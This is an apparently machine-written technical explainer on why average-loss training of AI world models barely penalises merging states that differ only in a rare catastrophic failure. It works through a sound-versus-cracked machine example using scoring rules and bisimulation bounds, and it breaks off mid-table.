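# Rare catastrophic branches and likelihood-based world-model training

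## World models, their training losses and the merging of states

A world model is a learned model that predicts the future observations or states of an environment, usually given the actions an agent takes. A robot can use one to compare several movements before making any of them, and a driving system can use one to generate the next few seconds of camera footage for each path open to it. Some agents query the model at every step to plan, while others learn their behaviour from trajectories it generates and then act without it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can also test a candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) by simulating it before deployment.

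科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's overview of the field, traces the idea of a world model to the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the brain holds a small-scale model of reality and rehearses events in it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning in 2018, with an agent that could practise a game inside a simulation it had learned. By late 2026, developers of robots, video generators and game engines had plans for world models, and DeepMind released Genie 4, a general-purpose world model, on 27 October.

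Most world models learn by minimising an average error over recorded experience. This average weights each possible future by its frequency, regardless of how harmful it is. A rare catastrophic branch, meaning a possible continuation with low probability and very large harm, therefore has little influence on what the model learns. If two situations differ only in such a branch, merging them into one state hardly changes the training loss.

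### From observations to predictions

An agent rarely observes the whole state of its environment. It has a history $h_t$ of observations and actions, from the first observation $o_0$ and the first action $a_0$ up to the latest observation $o_t$. A world model's encoder compresses this history into a latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$. A transition model $p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, with learned parameters $\theta$, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Prediction heads are networks that map the latent state to quantities one can check against experience, namely the observation, the reward, and whether the episode continues.

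Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing $z_t$ with the true state of the world. The latent state $z_t$ is a learned summary, and each of its values need not correspond to exactly one physical situation. Zhu's extreme case is an encoder that maps every history to the same constant. The transition model then predicts the next latent state perfectly, but the latent state is useless because it contains no information about the history.

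*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the DreamerV3 agent, whose latent state combines a recurrent memory of the past with a random representation drawn at each step. While the agent interacts with the environment, the encoder computes this representation from the memory and the current observation. Imagined trajectories have no observations, so a dynamics predictor draws the representation from the memory alone. At each of 16 imagined steps, an actor network picks an action, the memory updates, and the model's heads predict a reward and a continuation flag. A critic network estimates the value of what comes after those steps. Both the actor and the critic read only the latent state, so a distinction that the encoder drops is missing from the agent's decisions as well as its predictions.

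The later Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also separates compression from prediction. A tokenizer compresses video frames, and a dynamics model predicts the compressed frames given the actions. Wang and colleagues include a safety cost as an output in their general definition, alongside reward and termination. DreamerV3 has no safety cost output, so a catastrophe can appear in it only as a changed observation, a lower reward, or a continuation flag that drops from 1 to 0.

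### What the training losses average

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. An event that the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats when it occurs, and an event that it gave a probability of 0.0001 costs 9.2. Over $N$ recorded transitions, each with a history $h_i$, an action $a_i$ and a next observation $o'_i$, the average is

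$$L_{\log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(o'_i \mid h_i, a_i).$$

Minimising it is maximum likelihood, which Zhu gives as a standard way to fit a model of this kind. Grouping identical transitions makes the weights visible. Write $P(h,a)$ for how often a situation and action occur in the data, and $P(o' \mid h,a)$ for how often a given outcome follows:

$$L_{\log} = \sum_{h,a} P(h,a) \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid h,a)\,\bigl[-\ln p_\theta(o' \mid h,a)\bigr].$$

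In the expected training loss, an outcome that follows a situation one time in ten thousand has a weight of one ten-thousandth, multiplied by the frequency of that situation. A crash and a harmless flicker of the lights contribute the same amount to this loss if they are equally frequent and equally well predicted.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Despite this weighting, a model with unlimited data and capacity and a perfect optimiser would therefore give the rare branch its exact probability. Real models lack all three, so they make some errors, and minimising the average loss tends to leave those errors where they add least to it.

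Reconstruction loss penalises the model for failing to reproduce the observation from the latent state. The usual choice is squared error, which is log loss under a particular assumption. If the decoder's output $\hat o_t$ is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert o_t - \hat o_t \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, a forerunner of DreamerV3, and set the variance of its image predictions to one, which makes the image loss a squared error. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible images, weighted by frequency. If 9,999 continuations out of 10,000 show a machine running and one shows it in pieces, the best single image is the running machine with one ten-thousandth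 of the wreck blended in. A model with random latent states can avoid the blend by drawing a different latent state for each branch, but each branch still counts toward the training loss in proportion to its frequency.

Squared error also adds up over the whole image, so the size of a detail matters as well as its frequency. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that when a driving model computes the error on compressed video, every location has equal weight, and background and general appearance dominate the total. A distant pedestrian occupies very little of the picture and so contributes little to the error.

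Random latent states bring a difficulty of their own. The exact likelihood of a sequence of observations requires an integral over every possible sequence of latent states, and for neural networks nobody can compute it directly. PlaNet's training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. With the sign reversed, the bound becomes a loss, the variational objective:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Bigl( -\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\bigr] \Bigr).$$

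The first term is the reconstruction loss again. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution $q$, which uses the current observation, with the distribution that the transition model predicted without it. The term grows when the encoder adds information to the latent state that the transition model did not predict, so it acts as a penalty on that information. Keeping a detail lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions by more nats than it adds to the penalty.

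Hafner and colleagues adjust this balance in DreamerV3. The log-loss terms for observation, reward and continuation have weight 1. The divergence appears twice, once with weight 1 to train the transition model and once with weight 0.1 to make the encoder's output more predictable. Neither copy affects training while the divergence is below one nat. This keeps the model from making its latent states predictable by removing information from them.

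The outer expectation in the variational objective is taken over recorded experience, so an event's frequency again affects its weight in the loss. Hafner and colleagues drew PlaNet's training sequences uniformly at random from everything the agent had recorded. Newer systems often learn by removing noise from corrupted video representations, and their loss is also an average. *CausalDreamer* (2026) gives the Dreamer 4 loss as an expected squared error whose weights depend on the noise level and not on what happens in the scene. *Deep SPI* (2025) concludes that when a model learns from a store of past experience, one can be certain only of its average accuracy on that store.

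### The sound machine and the cracked machine

A small example makes the remaining definitions exact. A machine is either sound or cracked, and a faint visible mark shows which. In each cycle, the agent observes the machine, runs it, and finds out whether it failed. A sound machine never fails, while a cracked one fails catastrophically with probability $e = 0.0001$ per cycle. A machine's condition doesn't change for as long as it runs. A visit is one recorded cycle of one machine, and a share $w$ of the visits in the training data are to cracked machines.

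The example is a Markov chain, a set of states (here sound, cracked and failed) with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the others. Larger environments are also Markov chains once the agent's policy is fixed, provided that the states include everything the next step depends on. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions for such chains. The reachability probability of a set of states $B$ from a state $s$ is the probability that a path starting in $s$ ever enters $B$. Its bounded version, written $\Pr_s(\lozenge^{\le n} B)$, is the probability of entering $B$ within $n$ steps. For the machine, $B$ contains only the failed state. Reachability concerns whole paths, whereas the log loss above scores one transition at a time.

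A world model merges two different histories $h$ and $h'$ when it gives them the same latent state, $\phi(h) = \phi(h')$, and so predicts the same futures for both. For example, it merges the sound and cracked machines if its encoder ignores the mark. If the latent state is random, merging can be partial, since the distributions for the two machines can overlap without being identical. The excess loss from merging is the rise in average training loss when the model makes the best single prediction for both histories. It is very small for this machine.

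Much merging is harmless, and a compact model needs it. Two sound machines with different paint can share a latent state without making any forecast of failure worse. Bisimulation makes this idea exact by grouping states so that all members of a group have the same label, here "running" or "failed", and the same probability of moving into each group. Merging the members of a group preserves every reachability probability for the labelled states. The sound and the cracked machine fail this test because their probabilities of moving to "failed" are 0 and 0.0001. Spork and colleagues stress how strict the test is, since an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can break the equivalence. A training loss, by contrast, rises only a little for a small difference, and a small rise is easy to miss.

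Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that latent states compress the history in ways that can support accurate forecasts of observations but fail to group situations by what is reachable from them or by what actions would do. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model has made no dangerous merges. Some models are trained to preserve expected reward in the latent state instead of reconstructing observations.

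### Merging, missing data and partial observability

A model can assign the wrong risk to a cracked machine without merging any states. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong. This rule is useful here because the possible causes need different repairs.

The training log may contain no failures, for example because engineers retired every cracked machine on sight or because the log is short. Cracked machines fail on average once in 10,000 cycles, which is once in $10{,}000/w$ visits overall, so a smaller log may well contain no failures. Even if the encoder preserves the mark perfectly, the model then has no data on what the mark leads to, and reweighting the existing examples cannot supply it.

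Driving logs come close to this case. Collisions are rare on public roads, and the people recording the data usually avoid them, so even the dangerous scenes in the logs tend to end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 scenes of real crashes, starting each model half a second before the crash. The models generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes.

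Now suppose the log does contain failures, but the crack lies inside the housing and leaves no mark. This is partial observability. A newly met sound machine and a newly met cracked one have identical histories, so no encoder could separate them, and the right forecast is the average risk over both. Separating them would take a better sensor rather than a better loss. However, the history includes past observations as well as the current one. If the mark was visible yesterday and a cover hides it today, the model could have used yesterday's observation to tell the machines apart, and a model that has lost that information has merged them.

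In merging, the observations show the mark and the log contains the failures, but the latent state does not retain the distinction. Wang and colleagues call both this case and the hidden crack "state aliasing", but the hidden crack is not merging.

In trained systems the boundary is harder to draw. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) built TailWorld, a benchmark designed to supply a cue to the physical rule. A model receives a video of a collision, which carries evidence of how the objects bounce and how their masses compare. It then receives half a second of a new scene under the same rule, before any collision, and has to predict the next five seconds. Rare rules kept 5% of the training draws, while common rules received up to sixteen times as many. In the trajectories plotted for a rare rule, the predictions of MaNGO, one of the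 methods compared, were closer after the collision to the future under the common rule than to the true future. MaNGO underused the evidence it received, but because the benchmark compares only predicted motion, it cannot show whether the cue was missing from the latent state or was present but had too little effect on the prediction.

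## How little the loss rises when two states are merged

Average training loss rises when the model uses the same forecast for the sound machine and the cracked one. The size of that rise determines how strongly training pushes the model to distinguish them. The calculation starts with the forecast of the outcome alone (failed or still running) and adds the image of the machine later.

### The cost under log loss

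A model that separates the machines forecasts failure with probability 0 for a sound machine and $e$ for a cracked one. For a model that merges them, the best single forecast is the true failure frequency over all visits, $w e$, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. Replacing two forecasts with one changes the loss as follows:

- A cracked machine fails on a share $w e$ of visits. The loss there rises from $\ln(1/e)$ to $\ln(1/(w e))$, an increase of $\ln(1/w)$.
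- A cracked machine keeps running on a share of visits close to $w$. The loss there falls from about $e$ to about $w e$.
- A sound machine runs on a share $1-w$ of visits. The loss there rises from 0 to about $w e$.

The saving on cracked machines that survive and the extra loss on sound machines both come to about $w(1-w)e$ per visit, so they cancel, apart from terms of order $e^2$. The failures account for what is left:

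$$\Delta_{\log} \approx w\,e\,\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

With $w = 1/2$ and $e = 0.0001$, merging the two states raises the loss by about 0.000035 nats per visit. If only one visit in a thousand is to a cracked machine, the increase is about 0.0000007 nats. For any mix of machines, the increase never exceeds about $0.37e$ per visit, because $w\ln(1/w)$ peaks at 0.37, when 37% of the visits are to cracked machines.

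The exact formula uses the entropy $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is the lowest average log loss anyone can reach on an event of probability $p$:

$$\Delta_{\log} = H(w e) - w\,H(e).$$

The rise in loss per visit to a machine is the mutual information between the machine's condition and the outcome, which is the average number of nats by which knowing the condition lowers the loss. It is also a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of an average distribution minus the average of the separate entropies. Slonim and Tishby show in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck* that merging two clusters loses information equal to this divergence multiplied by the clusters' combined share of the data. If machines appear in only 1% of a robot's recorded steps, the rise in loss per step is one hundredth of the rise per visit.

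Slonim and Tishby used the formula to compress data. Their algorithm starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger loses the least information. They applied it to 5,765 character strings from two online discussion groups, and the information they wanted to keep was which group a string came from. Fifty clusters lost about 0.1% of that information, and six clusters still kept about 90%. Applied to a robot's log, the same procedure would merge the sound and cracked machines before any pair whose difference improved the forecasts more, which is the right order for compression.

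A test on new data would probably fail to detect the merge too. If an engineer compares the two models on 10,000 held-out visits, half of them to cracked machines, the expected difference in total loss is 0.35 nats. About 61% of such test sets contain no failures, and on those the two models have nearly identical losses.

### Why calibration checks miss it

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. The merged model is perfectly calibrated. With $w = 1/2$, it forecasts failure with probability 0.00005 on every visit, and the machines fail at exactly that rate over all visits.

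In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) split the expected value of any proper loss into miscalibration, a grouping term that measures the information lost when a model compresses its inputs, and the uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. The rise in loss from merging two states is a grouping term. *Beyond calibration* (2022), which estimates this term for neural networks, describes it as the variation of the true probabilities around their average among cases that get the same score. Adjusting the forecasts after training can repair miscalibration, but it cannot reduce the grouping term, because any adjustment still treats the merged cases alike.

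Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common cases, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet its grouping term under log loss is 0.37 nats. That is over ten thousand times the 0.000035 nats for the machines, and ordinary training would easily detect it. Their framework also has a separate term for differences that the inputs do not show. If the crack is hidden inside the housing, the 0.000035 nats belongs to that term.

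### The cost under squared error

Squared error gives a smaller number still. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the grouping term is the variance of the true probability within the merged group. In the machine example, the true probability is $e$ on a share $w$ of visits and 0 on the rest, so

$$\Delta_{\text{sq}} = w(1-w)\,e^2.$$

At $w = 1/2$ and $e = 0.0001$, merging raises the squared error by $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. The increase from merging is linear in $e$ under log loss and quadratic under squared error, so if the failure becomes ten times rarer, the increase falls tenfold under log loss and a hundredfold under squared error.

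| Failure probability $e$ | Log loss, $w = 1/2$ | Log loss, $w = 0.001$ | Squared error, $w = 1/2$ | Squared error, $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.0001 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 0.000001 | $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |

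The quadratic rule also applies when the failure appears only as a changed image and the decoder outputs a single average picture. Suppose the wreck changes 10,000 pixel values by 1 each, the full range of brightness. With the unit variance that PlaNet used, merging the states raises the loss by half of $w(1-w)e^2$ times 10,000. At $w = 1/2$ the increase is 0.0000125 nats, which is less than the log-loss figure even though the change fills much of a small image. If random latent states let the model avoid that average, the difference in risk enters the loss through the divergence between encoder and transition model, and in the ideal case the linear rule applies again.

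### Why the two losses differ

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, describe every smooth proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events with one weight function, $\omega(t)$. Let $q$ be the true probability and $p$ the forecast. The slope of the expected loss at $p$ is $(p-q)\,\omega(p)$, so the penalty for forecasting $p$ is the sum of these slopes between the truth and the forecast:

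$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,\omega(t)\,dt.$$

For squared error the weight is constant. For log loss it is $1/(t(1-t))$, which is close to $1/t$ for small probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same form with the weight $t^{-a}$, where a larger exponent $a$ puts more weight on errors near zero. Now fix the relative error, so that the forecast is always $m$ times the truth. Substituting $t = qu$ gives

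$$B(q \mid mq) = q^{2-a}\int_1^m (u-1)\,u^{-a}\,du.$$

The integral no longer contains $q$, so the penalty for a given relative error scales as $q^{2-a}$. This is quadratic in the true probability for squared error, where $a = 0$, and linear for log loss, where $a = 1$ near zero. The penalty for merging scales the same way for any $a$ below 2, because the true probability of the cracked machine and the shared forecast shrink together as $e$ falls.

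Two other losses fit the pattern. Buja and colleagues show that the usual loss for boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, corresponds to $a = 3/2$. The Itakura–Saito loss, $q/p - \ln(q/p) - 1$, has $a = 2$. The table gives the penalty for forecasting a tenth of the true probability. Each loss has its own scale, so the penalties are best compared within a row.

| Loss | $a$ near zero | Penalty at $q = 0.0001$ | Penalty at $q = 0.000001$ |
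|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Log loss | 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |
| Boosting loss | 3/2 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, a tenfold underestimate adds the same loss however rare the event is. This property would suit catastrophes, but the loss is a poor one to train on when the data contain only outcomes and no true probabilities. Buja and colleagues show that a loss has a lower bound only if $a$ is below 2. At $a = 2$, the loss on a machine that keeps running behaves like $\ln p$, which goes to minus infinity as the forecast $p$ approaches zero. A model could lower its training loss without limit by forecasting zero for any group of machines that happened not to fail in the log, even if those machines were cracked.

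The weight function can also be read as a weighting of decision thresholds. If an inspection prevents a failure and costs a fraction $c$ of what the failure would cost, inspecting is worthwhile when the probability of failure is at least $c$. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that squared error and log loss both average the cost of wrong decisions over all thresholds $c$. Squared error weights the thresholds equally, while log loss gives them weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which emphasizes rare, high-stakes events more. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the constant weight for squared error as 2.

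Merging the machines changes a decision only when $c$ is below $e$:

- If $c$ is below $w e$, the merged model recommends inspecting every machine. The needless inspections of sound machines cost $(1-w)c$ per visit.
- If $c$ lies between $w e$ and $e$, the merged model recommends no inspections. Leaving the cracked machines alone costs an extra $w(e-c)$ per visit.

Adding up these increases in loss over all thresholds gives $w(1-w)e^2$ with weight 2 and $w e \ln(1/w)$ with weight $1/c$, the same totals as before. Squared error is so insensitive to the merge because all the affected decisions lie in the lowest ten-thousandth of the threshold range, which gets no extra weight. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, depends only on the threshold $c = 1/2$, so merging the machines leaves it unchanged. Flores and colleagues found in an automated review that accuracy was the most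 common metric for such classifiers at two of three major 2024 conferences, ICML and FAccT.

Neither loss adapts its threshold weights to the harm, even when an engineer knows that a failure would kill people.

### A score that can see the error

Parulekar and Liu designed their shifted-power score to grade estimates of very small probabilities. It uses the weight

$$\omega_\varepsilon(t) = (t+\varepsilon)^{-a}$$

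with a small positive shift $\varepsilon$. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero, whereas the shift makes that penalty large but finite. This matters in practice because some sampling methods never find the rare event and return zero.

The exponent $a$ now determines whether overestimates or underestimates are penalized more. At $a = 1.5$, a guess ten times too high is penalized about as much as one ten times too low. Above 1.5, underestimates are penalized more. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each event's penalty by $q^{a-2}$, which cancels the scaling derived above, so a tenfold error receives about the same penalty however rare the event is. An optional rarity premium gives more weight to the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu suggest $a = 1.5$ with no premium for neutral comparisons of methods, and $a$ between 3 and 6 with a premium for audits of catastrophic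 risk.

These choices can change which method scores better. Parulekar and Liu scored estimates of how often small language models would produce particular words or symbols, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. At $a = 1.5$, their estimator beat an older one on two of the three models and tied on the third. At $a = 2$, the older estimator won because it tends to overestimate, and the score now penalized underestimates severely.

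The score would clearly reveal that the machines had been merged. With $w = 0.001$, the merged model's forecast for a cracked machine is a thousand times too low. At $a = 2$ and with a very small shift, the penalty for this error is nearly 1,000, compared with 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. However, the evaluator must know the true probability and grade cracked machines separately. Parulekar and Liu took their true probabilities from an earlier benchmark that ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, an event with probability one in a billion occurred only about four times. A world model learns from single outcomes, so the score can evaluate forecasts but cannot simply replace the training loss. The section "Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes" discusses changes to the training loss.

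### Does log loss punish tail errors without limit?

Statisticians often criticise log loss for the opposite reason, that it gives too much weight to rare events. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a critic who says the logarithmic rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to assign zero probability to something extremely improbable. In *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) object that minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as minimising expected log loss does, puts a large weight on fitting the tails of a distribution. They argue that this can worsen the fit to ordinary outcomes when the model is only approximately correct.

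The log loss penalty is infinite only when the forecast for an event that happens is exactly zero. The merged forecast for the cracked machine is above zero, so log loss doesn't reliably prevent the dangerous merge. Madani (2024) points out in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* that, for nonzero forecasts, the logarithm dampens the error, which is then multiplied by the event's true probability. In Madani's example, one outcome has probability 0.5 and another has probability 0.05. Halving the forecast for the common outcome raises the average loss as much as dividing the forecast for the rarer one by about a thousand.

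The numbers are more extreme for the cracked machine, which fails once in 10,000 cycles. If a model forecasts a failure probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, its loss is 2.3 nats higher when the machine fails and slightly lower on every other cycle. On average, the underestimate raises the loss by about 0.00014 nats per cycle of a cracked machine. A millionfold underestimate raises it by about 0.0013 nats. The average loss would rise by one nat only if the forecast were too low by a factor of about $10^{4343}$.

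Log loss penalizes overestimating $e$, the safe direction, more than underestimating it. Its exponent near zero is 1, below the balance point of 1.5, and a tenfold overestimate adds almost five times as much loss as a tenfold underestimate.

Merging never triggers the infinite penalty, because some of the machines in the merged group do fail and the best shared forecast is therefore above zero. With $w = 0.001$, that forecast is one in ten million. The loss when a cracked machine fails is then 16.1 nats, compared with 9.2 for a model that predicts the true risk. The 6.9-nat difference is substantial, but it arises on only one visit in ten million.

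Jewson and colleagues are right that a single extreme outcome can produce an enormous loss. If the decoder outputs only an average image, the wreck with 10,000 changed pixels produces a loss of about 5,000 nats when it occurs. However, a model that separates the machines has almost the same loss on the wreck, because its average image for a cracked machine gives the wreck a weight of only one ten-thousandth. The loss on the event can therefore be large even when merging the two states barely raises the overall loss.

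Some practical versions of log loss also remove the infinite penalty. Madani's evaluation discards forecasts below 0.01 and caps the loss at 4.6 nats, to stop rare new items from dominating the score. That suits a study of frequent items, but under the same rule, failure forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.00005 would score the same, and merging the machines would not raise the loss.

### What the visible mark is worth

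Reconstruction loss also covers the image of the machine, including the faint mark. Suppose the mark changes four pixels by 0.1 each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the latent state does not record the mark, the decoder's best output is the average image. With $w = 1/2$, each of the four pixels is then wrong by 0.05 on every visit. Under squared error with unit variance, the extra loss is

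$$\frac{1}{2}\,w(1-w) \times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the same variance formula, applied to pixel values. The mark adds about 144 times as much to the rise in loss as the danger it signals, which added 0.000035 nats, because the mark appears on every visit to a cracked machine and the failure on only one such visit in 10,000. With $w = 0.001$ both contributions are smaller, but the mark's is still about 29 times as large.

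So the pressure to keep the two states distinct depends mainly on how visible the mark is. Doubling the mark's contrast quadruples the loss added by failing to predict it. Making the failure a hundred times more harmful changes neither that loss nor the loss added by forecasting the failure less well. Failing to predict a harmless patch of paint that covers 400 pixels at a contrast of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats, a hundred times as much as the mark. If the mark's contrast drops below about 0.008, roughly two brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, it adds less to the loss than the failure forecast does, and both amounts are tiny.

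The figure of 0.005 nats depends on the assumed variance, and would be a hundred times larger if the decoder's standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1. In a model that does not reconstruct images, encoding the mark reduces the loss only by helping to predict later events. Even when encoding the mark improves reconstruction, the improvement has to outweigh any penalty on information in the latent state (see "When a trained model merges the states and when it does not").

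Keeping the mark in the latent state does not guarantee a correct forecast of failure either. The part of the model that predicts the outcome still has to learn how the mark relates to failure, and reconstructing the image does not help with that. With equal numbers of visits to sound and cracked machines, using the mark to predict failure still lowers the log loss by only 0.000035 nats per visit.

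## What merging does to long-run risk and to decisions

When a world model merges the sound and cracked machines, its predicted probability of failure in a single cycle is off by less than 0.0001. The error can grow large over thousands of cycles, and if failure is severe enough, even the single-cycle error matters.

### States that are almost equivalent

Exact bisimulation keeps the two machines apart because it demands identical transition probabilities. Approximate bisimulation allows a small tolerance, here the machine's own $e$. Spork and colleagues start from a symmetric list $R$ of pairs of states, which also pairs every state with itself. The list is an $e$-bisimulation if, for every pair $(s,t)$ in it, $s$ and $t$ have the same label and every set of states $A$ satisfies

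$$P(s \to A) \le P(t \to R(A)) + e.$$

Here $P(s \to A)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ into $A$ in one step, and $R(A)$ contains every state that $R$ pairs with a member of $A$. So for any move from $s$, a similar move from $t$ has a probability at most $e$ lower. If the only labels are "running" and "failed", the sound and cracked machines are $e$-bisimilar with $e = 0.0001$.

For any event that depends only on the next $k$ steps, the probabilities from two $e$-bisimilar states differ by at most

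$$1-(1-e)^k,$$

which is close to $ke$ while $ke$ is small. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this by matching the moves available from one state with those available from the other. Imagine both machines running side by side. At each step one can pair their next states so that the pair stays similar with probability at least $1-e$. The pair then stays similar for all $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^k$. Similar states have the same label, so the two runs can look different only in the remaining cases.

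This guarantee is useful over short horizons. Bian and Abate tried it on an invented weather model for a holiday resort, grouping a continuous humidity scale into 1,000 bins. The grouped model gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three, compared with the exact value of 0.3658.

Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound holds in general, using two states that behave exactly like the two machines. After $k$ steps, one state has probability 0 of having reached the target and the other has probability $1-(1-e)^k$. For $e = 0.0001$, the gap is about 0.01 after 100 cycles and 0.632 after 10,000.

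Bian and Abate also restate the gap as a guessing game. A fair coin toss selects one of the two machines, and an observer who sees only whether and when it fails guesses which machine it is. The best possible guess is right with probability 0.50005 after one cycle and 0.816 after 10,000 cycles.

Merging approximately bisimilar states can also combine states that behave very differently. Spork and colleagues describe a chain of states in which each is $e$-bisimilar to the next, yet the first never moves to a particular outcome and the last always does. If a model gives every neighbouring pair the same latent state, it merges the two ends as well. Log loss penalises this kind of merge heavily. If the chain consists of many equally common levels of wear, with failure probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, merging them all raises the loss by about 0.19 nats per visit, over 5,000 times the rise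 for the sound and cracked machines. The merges that log loss barely penalises are those in which every state has a low risk per step.

### Risk without a time limit

Without a time limit, closeness in one step guarantees nothing about the probability of ever reaching a target. For any positive $e$, however small, Spork and colleagues give an example with three states, each $e$-bisimilar to the other two, whose probabilities of ever reaching the target are 0, 1/2 and 1. The machines behave the same way, since a sound one never fails and a cracked one that keeps running eventually fails with probability 1.

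An extra label restores a guarantee. Suppose that exactly the states from which the target is unreachable carry a label of their own, and let $N$ be the number of steps until a run reaches either the target or one of these states. Then for $e$-bisimilar states $s$ and $t$,

$$\bigl|\Pr_s(\lozenge B) - \Pr_t(\lozenge B)\bigr| \le e\,\mathbb{E}_s[N].$$

Suppose, for instance, that every machine has some small risk of failure and engineers retire 1% of the running machines each cycle. A machine then runs for at most 100 cycles on average before it fails or retires. If two kinds of machine differ by 0.0001 in their failure probability per cycle, their lifetime failure probabilities differ by at most 0.01. Spork and colleagues show that this bound is also tight.

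The theorem's guarantee does not cover a model that merges the original sound and cracked machines. Only a sound machine carries the extra label, because it can never fail, and this difference in labels means the two are no longer $e$-bisimilar. The label therefore encodes a distinction that an averaged loss barely penalizes a model for losing.

Spork and colleagues call the label a natural assumption. It is natural in their field because a model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a complete description of a system, routinely starts by finding the states that cannot reach the target. A world model, however, learns only from recorded experience, and no amount of it can show that a failure probability is zero. Even ruling out a probability of 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cycles without a failure.

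*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) protects labels in a learned model by reserving part of the latent state for them. But these labels record facts about the current state, such as whether the machine has failed. Reserving space for a "can never fail" label would require already knowing which machines are sound.

Two states can also look exactly equivalent when they are not. If the log contains no failures, a model fitted to it sets $e$ to 0, which makes the two machines exactly bisimilar in the model. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) use a distance between states that ranges from 0, for exact bisimilarity, to 1. The difference between two states' reachability probabilities is never larger than this distance. In one of their examples, one state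 loops forever and another leaves its loop for the target with probability $\varepsilon$. The distance between them is 0 when $\varepsilon = 0$ and 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$. They warn that merging such states may be unsafe if the transition probabilities are uncertain.

Some merges are safe from this jump. Fatmi and colleagues compare a fair coin with a slightly biased one, each tossed until it lands on tails. If the bias is $\varepsilon$, the distance is at most $2\varepsilon$, because both games soon end in the same place. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that two bisimilar states remain close under every sufficiently small error if and only if one can pair their runs so that they meet in the very same state with probability 1. Two machines that run forever without changing condition don't meet this requirement,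 because their runs never reach a common state.

An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time. In the 2025 experiments, nine of the thirteen families of benchmark models shrank to the same size whether or not the merging had to be robust. Among the exceptions, ordinary merging reduced one model of an anonymity protocol from 111,294 states to 81, while robust merging reduced it only to 38,770. However, the algorithm needs an explicit list of states and transition probabilities, which a neural world model does not normally provide.

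### The machine over 10,000 cycles

A model that merges the machines forecasts failure with probability $we$ in every cycle. Over 10,000 cycles this becomes $1-(1-we)^{10{,}000}$, and the forecast is the same for both machines:

| Machine | True failure probability | Merged forecast, $w = 1/2$ | Merged forecast, $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
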